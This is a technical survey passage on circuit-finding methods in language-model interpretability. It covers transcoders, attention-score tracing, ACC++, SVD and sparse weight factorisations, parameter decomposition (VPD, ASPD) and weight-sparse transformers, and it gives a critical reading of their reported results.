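The researchers had proposed changing the penalty to add up the lengths for each layer separately, which would remove the discount. A third commenter had tried this on Qwen3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers, so the new penalty may not be enough.

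The evidence from language models is less clear, because cross-layer transcoders don't always concentrate their active features in early layers. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. But in the cross-layer transcoders that Lindsey and colleagues describe, the number of active features generally rose through the network and fell sharply only in the last few layers.

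The researchers also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B completing a passage from the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features, and from that graph the model appeared to have simply memorised the text. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit, so the per-layer transcoders might have added steps that the model doesn't use. That is less likely because suppressing the general features changed the answer.

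### Tracing attention as well

Because attention patterns are frozen, a graph can leave out the most important part of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct.

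Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by breaking down the score that a head gives to each token before the softmax:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q is the stream at the attending token, x_k is the stream at the token it might attend to, and W is a fixed matrix for the head. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, as in the earlier analysis by Ge and colleagues. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

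That second calculation is difficult with transcoders because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The team instead trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans just one layer. But this makes edges through MLPs nonlinear, and keeping them linear was the main reason for using transcoders.

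In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally", but only in the attention-score calculations of 3–10% of the heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for an aunt instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to features that mark an answer as correct, and moving those features to a wrong option changed Haiku's choice. However, the method explains a head's score for only one token at a time, while the softmax makes attention to each token depend on the scores of all the others. Someone therefore still has to look through the scores by hand to see why a head didn't attend elsewhere.

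OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces the attention layers too. Its Complete Replacement Models, which the team's *Llamascopium* dates to February 2026, combine transcoders with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). Lorsa units appear as extra nodes in the graph, and users can see which pairs of features made each one attend to a particular token. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

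Another approach is to retrain the model so that its attention is simpler, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does with GPT-2. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution required 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. But those graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may use its attention heads differently.

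## Factorising pretrained weight matrices without training a dictionary

Some researchers use matrix algebra to split the network's own weight matrices into simpler parts, so they don't have to train a dictionary or a replacement model. Exact factorisations also leave no reconstruction error. But the weights alone don't show which parts matter for a behaviour, so the main methods all use activations to identify them.

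### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along one direction, v, multiplies that amount by a strength, σ, and writes it along another direction, u. The v directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions. The number of parts is at most the smaller dimension of the matrix.

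Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, p = 2a + b and q = a + 2b. SVD gives two parts. One reads a + b and adds 1.5 times that sum to both outputs. The other reads a − b, adds half of it to p and subtracts half from q. Together they reproduce the matrix exactly:

p = 1.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b) = 2a + b
q = 1.5(a + b) − 0.5(a − b) = a + 2b

Each part connects to both inputs and both outputs, so the two parts have eight connections in total, compared with four weights in the original matrix. SVD also limits the number of parts and requires them to be at right angles to each other, so it can't give every feature its own part when a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

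### Why a head attends where it does

Like the attention tracing of Kamath and colleagues, ACC++ addresses why a head attends to one token and not another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an improved version of attention-causal communication (ACC), an earlier method by two of the same researchers.

Both methods break down the head's score before the softmax, x_qᵀ Ω x_k, where x_q and x_k are the streams at the attending token and the other token. The fixed matrix Ω is the product of the head's query and key matrices, and its SVD turns the score into a sum:

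score = Σₖ σₖ (x_q · uₖ)(vₖ · x_k)

A term is large and positive when the attending token has a large positive component along uₖ and the other token has one along the matching vₖ. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. Franco and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that these directions often align with meaningful features.

Many models encode position by rotating the query and key vectors, which would normally give Ω a different value for every distance between tokens. ACC++ applies an equivalent transformation to the token vectors instead, so each head needs only one SVD.

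ACC++ then has four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual stream at the attending token into the outputs of the embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Score the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients. Remove them from the highest score down until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.

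The method repeats steps 2 to 4 for the tokens the head could attend to. It starts from components that directly affect the answer's logit and works upstream. It applies the same steps to each head that supplied a signal, until no heads are left to explain.

In the last layer of GPT-2 small, pairing 144 earlier components with 64 directions gives about 9,200 candidates for each side. The earlier method, ACC, chose components and directions separately. If it chose five components and four directions, for example, its signal included all 20 combinations, even if only three mattered.

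ACC also used a linear approximation of attention, whereas ACC++ measures each signal's effect after the softmax. Suppose a head's scores for two tokens are 5 and 3, which give the first token a weight of 0.88. Signal A contributes 2 to the first score only, and signal B contributes 3 to both. Removing B leaves scores of 2 and 0 and the weight unchanged, while removing A makes the scores equal and lowers the weight to 0.5. Only A explains why the first token gets more weight than the second, although B contributes more to the first token's score.

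The threshold depends on how many tokens the head can attend to. For IOI, it is 2.5 divided by that number, so with 15 tokens the attention weight has to fall below 0.17. A lower multiplier produces larger graphs. Franco and colleagues chose the multiplier from the distribution of attention weights, and say they don't yet have a rule that works for any dataset.

### Smaller graphs

ACC++ graphs have 50–99% fewer edges than ACC graphs:

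| Task | Model | Average edges, ACC | Average edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| IOI | Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-160M | 177 | 88 |
| Gendered pronouns | GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 |
| Gendered pronouns | Pythia-160M | 132 | 52 |
| Gendered pronouns | Gemma 2 2B | 806 | 7 |

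The number of nodes fell too, from 205 to 85 for IOI in GPT-2 small and from 688 to 87 in Gemma.

Franco and colleagues say the smaller graphs still account for the same attention decisions. This follows from the method, because step 4 stops only once it has removed enough signals to bring the attention weight below the threshold. Accounting for those decisions doesn't show that the graph accounts for the model's answer.

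Two other tests give more independent evidence. ACC++ circuits overlapped with reference circuits about as much as ACC circuits did, in a comparison that also included ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning. Overlap is a weak test, but it suggests that the edges ACC++ dropped weren't needed to recover the known components. In the second test, removing or strengthening ACC++ signals in the running model changed performance on IOI more than doing the same to random signals, even though the altered activations stayed very close to the originals. Neither test ablates everything outside the circuit, so neither gives a faithfulness score.

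ACC++ edges explain where a head attends. The method doesn't factorise the matrices that determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. It also doesn't trace signals back through MLPs. In Gemma 2 2B's answer to "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the seventeenth-layer MLP writes a signal that makes a later head attend to "Dallas", and that head moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The graph doesn't show what caused the MLP to write the signal.

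### One task, several circuits

ACC++ traces each prompt separately, so Franco and colleagues could compare circuits across 3,000 IOI prompts, leaving out those the model got wrong. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups by which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by the sentence's wording, and in Gemma 2 2B, neither pattern was clear.

The difference in GPT-2 small appears in one of the name movers that Wang and colleagues found. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that signal. This can't work when the correct name comes first, so the name mover relies on more general signals about repeated structure. A circuit averaged over both kinds of prompt would include the same head but would not show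 that it finds the name in two different ways.

### How many signals have a recognisable meaning

To label the signals from 100 IOI prompts, Franco and colleagues searched 10,000 texts for the places where each signal was strongest. A language model with 70 billion parameters generated a short description from the top 40 examples. A second model then classified the top 20 examples, mixed with 20 random ones, by whether they fitted the description.

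| Model | Signals | Median accuracy of the judge | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 70% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 65% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22,223 | 60% | 31% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, and an earlier study of SAE features reported 76%. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often on the top examples than on the random ones. This is a lenient criterion, which the researchers describe as a way to tell signals from noise. The test may also overstate the quality of the descriptions, because the first model wrote them after seeing the 20 top examples. Even so, more than two-thirds of the signals in Gemma, the largest of the three models, failed the test.

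### What the single forward pass leaves out

Franco and colleagues say that ACC++ needs only one forward pass per prompt, with no replacement model, patching or corrupted input. This is true of the tracing, but that count leaves out several other calculations:

- An SVD for every head, done once per model.
- Forward passes over the whole set of prompts to choose the threshold.
- Integrated gradients with 64 steps, followed by the removal of candidates, on both sides of every attention decision in the graph. These use stored activations, so they need no further passes through the model.
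- The labels. Someone has to store activations for 10,000 texts, run the 70-billion-parameter model once for each signal, and run a 27-billion-parameter judge four times. For the GPT-2 small signals above, that comes to about 13,400 runs of the first model and 53,000 of the second.

For a model as small as GPT-2, generating the labels takes far more computation than finding the circuits. A researcher who only wants to know which heads are involved can skip the labels, but the edges then have no descriptions.

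### Exact SVD of MLP weights

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) present Native Network Anatomy (NaNA), a framework that applies SVD to MLP weight matrices. They call each component of a matrix a detector–effector unit because one of its vectors detects a pattern in the input and the other determines the effect on the output.

NaNA splits the matrices without using activations, but it needs them to choose the important units. It scores a unit by how strongly the prompt activates it and how much its output supports a chosen token. It then keeps or removes the highest-scoring units to see how the prediction changes. In models from the GPT-2 family, Xue and Andrzejak found that a few units could recover the prediction, and that NaNA was orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a dictionary. Most of the speedup presumably comes from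 skipping the training. Because the score measures a direct contribution to the output, it can miss units that act through later layers.

A small number of units can still have many connections. Each SVD unit in GPT-2 small's MLP output matrices connects to all 3,072 neurons and all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, which makes 3,840 connections, so keeping ten units would leave 38,400.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) fold the biases into the attention and MLP matrices, split the matrices with SVD, and learn which of the resulting directions matter for a task. They find that a single head can carry out several independent computations along different directions. The directions come from the weights, but learning which ones matter for a new task requires another training run.

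Applying SVD to a whole matrix may not give the most useful directions. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, cut the matrices of Gemma 2 2B into blocks of input columns and applied SVD to each block. They ran the model on 16,384 tokens and measured how much of each matrix's output lay along the resulting directions. In the layer-12 MLP output matrix, a direction from a block captured 12.2% of the output on average, compared with 1.5% for the same number of directions from the whole matrix.

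The comparison favours the directions from the blocks. With the default settings, each method supplies 36 directions for an MLP output matrix. Directions from the whole matrix are at right angles to each other, so their shares can't total more than 100%, and the average can't exceed 2.8%. The shares for the blocks total about 440%, so many of their directions must overlap and capture the same output repeatedly. The result therefore doesn't show that 36 block directions together explain more of the output than 36 directions from the whole matrix.

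Manvi and Tajreen also found that, in gated MLPs, the matrix that a gate multiplies failed their tests until they scaled it by the gate's average activation over a set of texts. Even the matrix they factorised therefore depended on activations.

### Factors with few connections

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) gives up exactness to get units with fewer connections. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W by a product of two matrices, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit. For an input h, unit i has the activation

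zᵢ = h · Aᵢ

and adds zᵢBᵢ to the output. SWD chooses A and B to

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖²
with at most K nonzero numbers in A and B combined.

The average is over activations from a sample of ordinary text, called calibration data. These activations affect which weights survive. Suppose we could keep only two of the three weights in the small network t = ReLU(2a + b + 3c − 2). Judged by size alone, the weight to drop is b's. But if the calibration data consists of the clean input (1, 1, 0) and the corrupted input (0, 1, 0), dropping c's weight costs nothing because c is never active:

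| Weight dropped | Squared error in the weights | Average squared error on the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 9 | 0 |

Finding the best A and B is computationally intractable for large matrices, so Yan and colleagues borrow an approximate solver, Double Sparse Factorization, from research on compressing models:

1. Hold B fixed and fit A by least squares.
2. Keep the largest entries of A, up to its share of the budget, and set the rest to zero.
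3. Repeat these two steps several times, with a correction term that brings the two solutions together.
4. Hold A fixed and update B in the same way.
5. After 40 rounds for GPT-2 or eight for the larger models, fix the positions of the nonzero entries and refit the values in one of the matrices.

"Sparse" is relative here. In the main setting, A and B together have half as many nonzero numbers as W. In GPT-2 small's MLP output matrices, this gives 768 units that on average read from 1,344 of the 3,072 neurons and write to 192 of the 768 stream dimensions. In a sparser setting, with a quarter as many nonzero numbers as W, each unit still reads from an average of 576 neurons, which is too many for a person to inspect one by one.

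### Choosing and testing the circuit

To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues score each unit with a gradient:

score = average of max(0, zᵢ × ∂g/∂zᵢ)

Here g is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and the average is over a set of task prompts. They rank the units, take the top k, and test them on new prompts in two ways. In one test they set every other unit to its average activation, and in the other they set the chosen units to their averages. With g averaged over the prompts,

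sufficiency = g with only the chosen units intact / g with all units intact

necessity drop = g with all units intact − g with the chosen units ablated

The method doesn't need matched corrupted prompts, but it does need right and wrong answers, as well as activations and gradients for every task. The scores and averages came from 600 prompts for IOI and 80,000 for Greater-Than. Choosing the Greater-Than circuit therefore took far more text than factorising the matrix, which used 16,384 tokens.

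### Comparison with transcoders

Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP output matrix at a time, using SWD or a transcoder trained on the same matrix. They normally compared circuits only when the two replacements gave the model nearly the same cross-entropy loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text), with a difference of at most 0.001. The table gives the amount of text each method used and the resulting change in loss, for SWD's main setting and the narrower of two transcoders:

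| Model | SWD | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 tokens (+0.0009) | 2.05 million tokens (+0.0005) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 tokens (+0.0007) | 25.2 million tokens (+0.0015) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2,048 tokens (−0.0004) | 134 million tokens (+0.0004) |

SWD used less than 1% as much text in each case. The amount of text doesn't measure computation, because the solver makes many passes over the matrix while a transcoder trains by gradient descent.

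SWD's circuits also had fewer "active edges" on all four tasks in GPT-2 small and on the three tasks tested in the Qwen models. The same was true when they were compared with a version of another method that trains components of the weights. An active edge here is a nonzero weight that joins a unit to a single neuron or stream dimension, not a connection between two units as in most circuit graphs.

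That definition accounts for much of the difference. In one test on Greater-Than, with ablated units set to zero, SWD needed 12,303 active edges to retain the full task score and a transcoder needed 184,320, or 15 times as many. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 edges, so the transcoder circuit contains 48 features. SWD units in the sparser setting have 768 edges on average, so the SWD circuit probably has about 16 units. If so, it has a third as many units as the transcoder circuit, and the other factor of five comes from each unit having fewer edges. That SWD setting also raised the model's loss by 0.0083, so it wasn't one of the matched comparisons.

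Counting weights this way favours SWD over transcoders. A transcoder feature may read from thousands of neurons and still have one clear meaning. An SWD unit that writes to 192 stream dimensions is not necessarily easier to understand, because individual stream dimensions usually have no particular meaning.

Transcoders also normally replace a whole MLP, including its nonlinear step. Yan and colleagues compared SWD with a transcoder used this way in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. SWD often needed fewer edges to reach a given necessity drop, but the transcoder was competitive in several tests of sufficiency and in several comparisons that counted units.

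### Does the sparsity help?

SWD might find small circuits simply because it splits the matrix into units, whether or not those units are sparse. To test this, Yan and colleagues compared SWD with two exact factorisations of the same GPT-2 matrix. One was the SVD that NaNA uses, and the other used random orthogonal directions, drawn ten times. Both reproduced the model's loss almost perfectly, so approximation error put neither at a disadvantage.

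SVD and the random directions both needed more active edges than SWD for the same sufficiency or necessity. Part of this gap again follows from the definition, since a dense unit has two and a half times as many edges as an average SWD unit in the main setting. Counting units is a fairer comparison. By that measure, SVD and the random directions were competitive with SWD on IOI and at low levels of necessity on Docstring, while SWD needed fewer units in most other cases. Sparse factors therefore seem to help even when units are counted instead of edges, but less consistently.

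### Factorising without any text

SWD can also work from weights alone by minimising ‖W − AB‖², which treats every input direction as equally important. When the factors had a quarter as many nonzero numbers as W, the relative error in the weights was 0.37, compared with 0.42 when SWD used calibration data. But calibration gave a lower loss when the factors were very sparse, because it preserved the input directions that occur in real text.

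The units from the data-free version still produced small circuits. With one moderately sparse setting, three units gave a sufficiency of 0.96 on Docstring, and 256 of the 768 units gave 0.99 on Greater-Than. Fewer small circuits scored highly on gendered pronouns. Yan and colleagues suggest using this version to follow how units change at each step of a model's training, though they haven't tried it. The factorisation needs no data, but scoring the units and computing the averages that replace them still requires running the model on task prompts.

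### Replacing every matrix in GPT-2

Replacing one matrix leaves most of the network intact, so Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with their factors. The factors had 26.8 million nonzero numbers, about 32% as many as the originals.

Errors now built up across layers. After factorisation with 4.2 million tokens, the loss was 3.90. The team then trained the nonzero values on another 16.4 million tokens, without changing their positions, and the loss fell to 3.44. They compared this with a model of the same size that they had trained from scratch to have mostly zero weights:

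| Model | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SWD before further training | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| SWD after further training | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2.88 billion tokens | 3.45 |

SWD used about 0.7% as much text, but it started from a GPT-2 that OpenAI had already trained. By these figures, converting an existing model takes far less text than training a sparse one. The team didn't run transcoders in this experiment, so it can't be used to compare them with SWD.

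The two models' circuits were about equally good on Greater-Than and gendered pronouns. On Docstring and IOI, SWD's circuits still worked, but ablating the sparse model's circuit had almost no effect or even improved the model's score, possibly because its circuits could include only MLP channels. IOI in the original GPT-2 small depends heavily on attention heads, so a search that leaves them out may miss most of the mechanism.

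The extra training optimised the factors to predict text well rather than to match the original matrices. The circuit therefore describes a modified copy of GPT-2, which may compute its answers differently from the original.

### Scores relative to the replacement

SWD's sufficiency score compares a circuit with the replacement it came from, not with the original model. If a replacement did only half as well as the original on IOI, a circuit that kept all of that performance would still score 1. Matching the loss on general text makes this less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that two replacements are equally good at a particular task.

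A more serious problem is that SWD's sufficiency score, unlike the faithfulness score that Arora and colleagues use, doesn't subtract the performance that remains when everything is ablated. When only one matrix has been replaced, the rest of the network can do much of the task by itself. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 with all units intact and 3.2 with every unit in that matrix ablated. An empty circuit would then have a sufficiency of 3.2 / 3.5 = 0.91, but a faithfulness of 0. The three-unit Docstring circuit's score of 0.96 therefore means little without the score for an empty circuit.

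The necessity drop is more informative here because it measures how much performance depends on the chosen units, but it can't show how the rest of the network uses their output.

### What the units respond to

Yan and colleagues ranked 9,208 units from all the MLP output matrices of GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, but examined the meaning of only six, the top two from each of layers 6, 8 and 10. A language model labelled these from the texts that activated them most. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, including one that was active on years in phrases like "published in 1758". The other two responded to punctuation and to the names of species. The labels fit the task fairly well, but the six units ranked between 32nd and 129th overall.

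The team also tried SWD on attention, using a sum over pairs of query and key units much like the one in ACC++. The clearest example among 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and pair involved a query unit in layer 9. Removing it shifted the head's attention sharply towards the first token and changed one attention weight by 0.78. This shows that an SWD unit can control where a head attends, but the best case out of 2,160 doesn't show how often that happens.

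Units in an MLP's input matrix are harder to interpret separately because their outputs add up before the nonlinear step. So the effect of removing one can depend on which others are active, as with the AND and OR gates in patching. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the team found moderate interactions of this kind across many pairs of units.

SWD's units also aren't unique. They can change with the calibration text, the starting point and the number of nonzero weights allowed, whereas an exact SVD gives essentially the same parts every time unless some of their strengths are equal. Yan and colleagues therefore describe SWD's circuits as explanations specific to a task and a procedure. Comparing circuits from several factorisations of the same matrix would show which parts of an explanation depend on the factorisation.

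## Learning weight components and training sparse models

Many factorisations can reproduce the same weight matrix, so a researcher needs a reason to prefer one. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) splits the weights into parts that are each unnecessary on most inputs. A more drastic option is to train a new network with so few nonzero weights that people can read them one by one. Both approaches take far more computation than the factorisations in the previous section.

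### Splitting weights into removable parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, V, and writes along another, U, like a component of an SVD. But different subcomponents' directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate features in superposition. Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the subcomponents leave out.

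*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two earlier methods that VPD builds on. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) split a network into components that sum to the original and kept only those with the highest attributions on each input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced rank-one subcomponents and a learned estimate of which ones the network needs for each input. Researchers tested both methods mainly on toy models.

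In VPD, a second neural network makes this estimate. It reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent an importance value, g, between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means the output depends on the subcomponent. A value of 0 means that removing it, partly or completely, should leave the output unchanged. To test these values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

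where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, and the model should still make the same predictions.

Suppose each weight in the small network t = ReLU(2a + b + 3c − 2) is its own subcomponent. On the clean input (1, 1, 0), the subcomponents for a and b must have an importance of 1 because removing either one turns t off, while c's can be 0. On the corrupted input (0, 1, 0), all three can be 0 because t stays off no matter which are removed.

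A decomposition could also include two useless subcomponents, 4a and −4a. They cancel, so the weights still add up correctly, and removing both on the clean input changes nothing. But removing only −4a raises the output from 1 to 5. A test that removed everything unimportant at once would miss this problem. VPD tries removing different combinations, so it penalises a decomposition that gives both an importance of 0.

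### The five loss terms

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original model's predictions when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence when gradient ascent chooses r to do as much damage as possible |
| Importance | High importance values |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | The squared size of Δ |

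The adversarial and frequency terms are the main additions to SPD. The frequency term is included because one rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated functions, one when the input points along V and the other when it points the opposite way. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions.

If s is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text, the importance and frequency penalties together are proportional to

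s + ½ s log₂(1 + s)

A subcomponent that is fully important on 100 tokens has a penalty of about 433. Dividing those tokens equally between two subcomponents reduces the total penalty to about 384, so training favours the split.

### Edges between subcomponents

A subcomponent's activation is a = V · x, where x is the input to its matrix. On a given prompt, the edge from subcomponent i to a later subcomponent j is

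edge = (∂aⱼ/∂aᵢ) × aᵢ × gᵢ

The backward pass stops at all other subcomponents, so the gradient covers only direct effects.

This gradient passes through the model's own nonlinear functions, so it changes with the prompt, whereas the weights behind a transcoder edge are fixed. VPD's nodes are made of weights, but most of its edges depend on activations. The gradient also underestimates the effect of a connection through an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token.

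Pairs of query and key subcomponents are an exception. The strength of their connection is fixed for each head and each distance between tokens. The researchers compute this strength from weights and need activations only to work out whether the pair usually raises or lowers the attention score.

Hundreds of subcomponents are active on most prompts. Another round of optimisation selects the ones needed for a particular prediction. On one prompt, this left 150 subcomponents or six, depending on the masks used.

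### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, and an average of 205 were active at each token position, or about 8.5 per matrix.

The table gives the model's loss with different masks, leaving out Δ. The last column shows how far through its original training the model had reached the same loss:

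| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random masks do better than keeping only the important subcomponents, presumably because the masks leave the unimportant ones about half on. The 205 active subcomponents therefore do not account for everything the model does.

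Adversarial masks do much more damage. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25.3 after 160 steps, even though the search couldn't mask subcomponents with an importance of 1. The researchers don't think a good decomposition has to survive every attack, because an adversary can combine many tiny side effects that rarely matter in practice. But they expect that future versions can be much more robust.

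Training VPD took about 13 billion tokens, compared with 4.2 million for Yan and colleagues' factorisation of GPT-2 small. The published dimensions of VPD's network for estimating importance imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the analysed model has.

### Comparison with transcoders

The team also replaced all four MLPs at once, using either VPD or transcoders. At equal sparsity, VPD increased the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, whether the team measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters.

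However, VPD trains to match the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to match each MLP's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions as well, VPD's overall advantage disappeared. The results then depended on what the transcoders received as input. It could be either the original model's activations (clean input) or activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders (passed-on errors). The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD:

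| Method | Tested on clean input | Tested with passed-on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean input | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with passed-on errors | About 1.6–2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders matched or beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but did very badly under the others. A transcoder trained with passed-on errors can learn to correct them, which the original MLP doesn't do. VPD's stability across conditions is therefore better evidence in its favour than its lead in the first comparison.

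VPD also seems less likely to split one unit into many near-copies, a problem that made Drori's masked transcoders hard to read. VPD used about 6,500–7,000 subcomponents (counted slightly differently from the figure above) when given anywhere from half to four times the usual number. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. Random masks discourage near-copies because they often leave several copies on together, which makes the output too large.

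But VPD's subcomponents vary between training runs. The average cosine similarity between a direction and its closest match in another run was 0.48 for the directions the subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read. For per-layer transcoders, it was 0.81 with their usual training and 0.44 when they were trained on the final predictions. VPD's subcomponents may be real parts of the weights even if they aren't the only sensible way to divide them.

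### Attention and editing

Unlike transcoders, VPD treats attention and MLP matrices the same way, and any combination of its subcomponents is a set of weights that the original architecture can run.

This let Bushnaq and colleagues find attention behaviour that spans several heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent were important on nearly every token, and together they directed attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. A search that used whole heads as nodes would have split this mechanism across several nodes.

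Researchers can also edit a subcomponent directly. The team changed one subcomponent's output so that the model would predict the letter "o" in emoticons. LoRA, a standard way of training a small update to a model's weights, did better, and the team had deliberately chosen an easy example. The experiment shows that such edits are possible, but not that they are the best option.

### Linking weight components to features

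VPD may not work as well in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested it on one matrix from each of three models against their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). They gave a language model four examples that activated the same component and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For components from Gemma 2 2B, it chose correctly 62% of the time with ASPD but only 20% with VPD, the rate expected from guessing. However, the researchers were testing a rival to their own method, and they didn't decompose a whole model as the original VPD study did.

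ASPD trains something like an SAE together with the components of a weight matrix. Each feature switches one rank-one component on or off, and the active components must reproduce the matrix's output, so training doesn't need to work backwards from the model's final predictions. Cao and colleagues applied it to an attention matrix in Qwen3 8B, using 2 billion tokens.

ASPD omits VPD's losses for matching the original weights and for robustness to different ablations, because these had mixed or harmful effects. Its components therefore don't have to add up to the original matrix. ASPD's framework treats a transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, so weight components and dictionary features are not sharply distinct. ASPD's edges use the same formula as expected residual attribution (ERA).

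### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the weights themselves easier to read. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after each update they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, usually allowing one in four to be nonzero wherever they applied the limit.

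Each neuron in a sparse model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many dimensions. An edge is a single nonzero weight that the network uses, so there is no dictionary and no reconstruction error.

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they trained a mask over neurons, attention channels and the points where blocks read from or write to the residual stream, minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. They set each removed node to its average activation over the training data, so the search used activations but didn't need corrupted prompts.

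The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. At the same loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. As with Sparse Weight Decomposition, part of this difference comes from counting nonzero weights as edges. Ablating the sparse circuits severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, but the researchers acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

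### Two circuits that people can read

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

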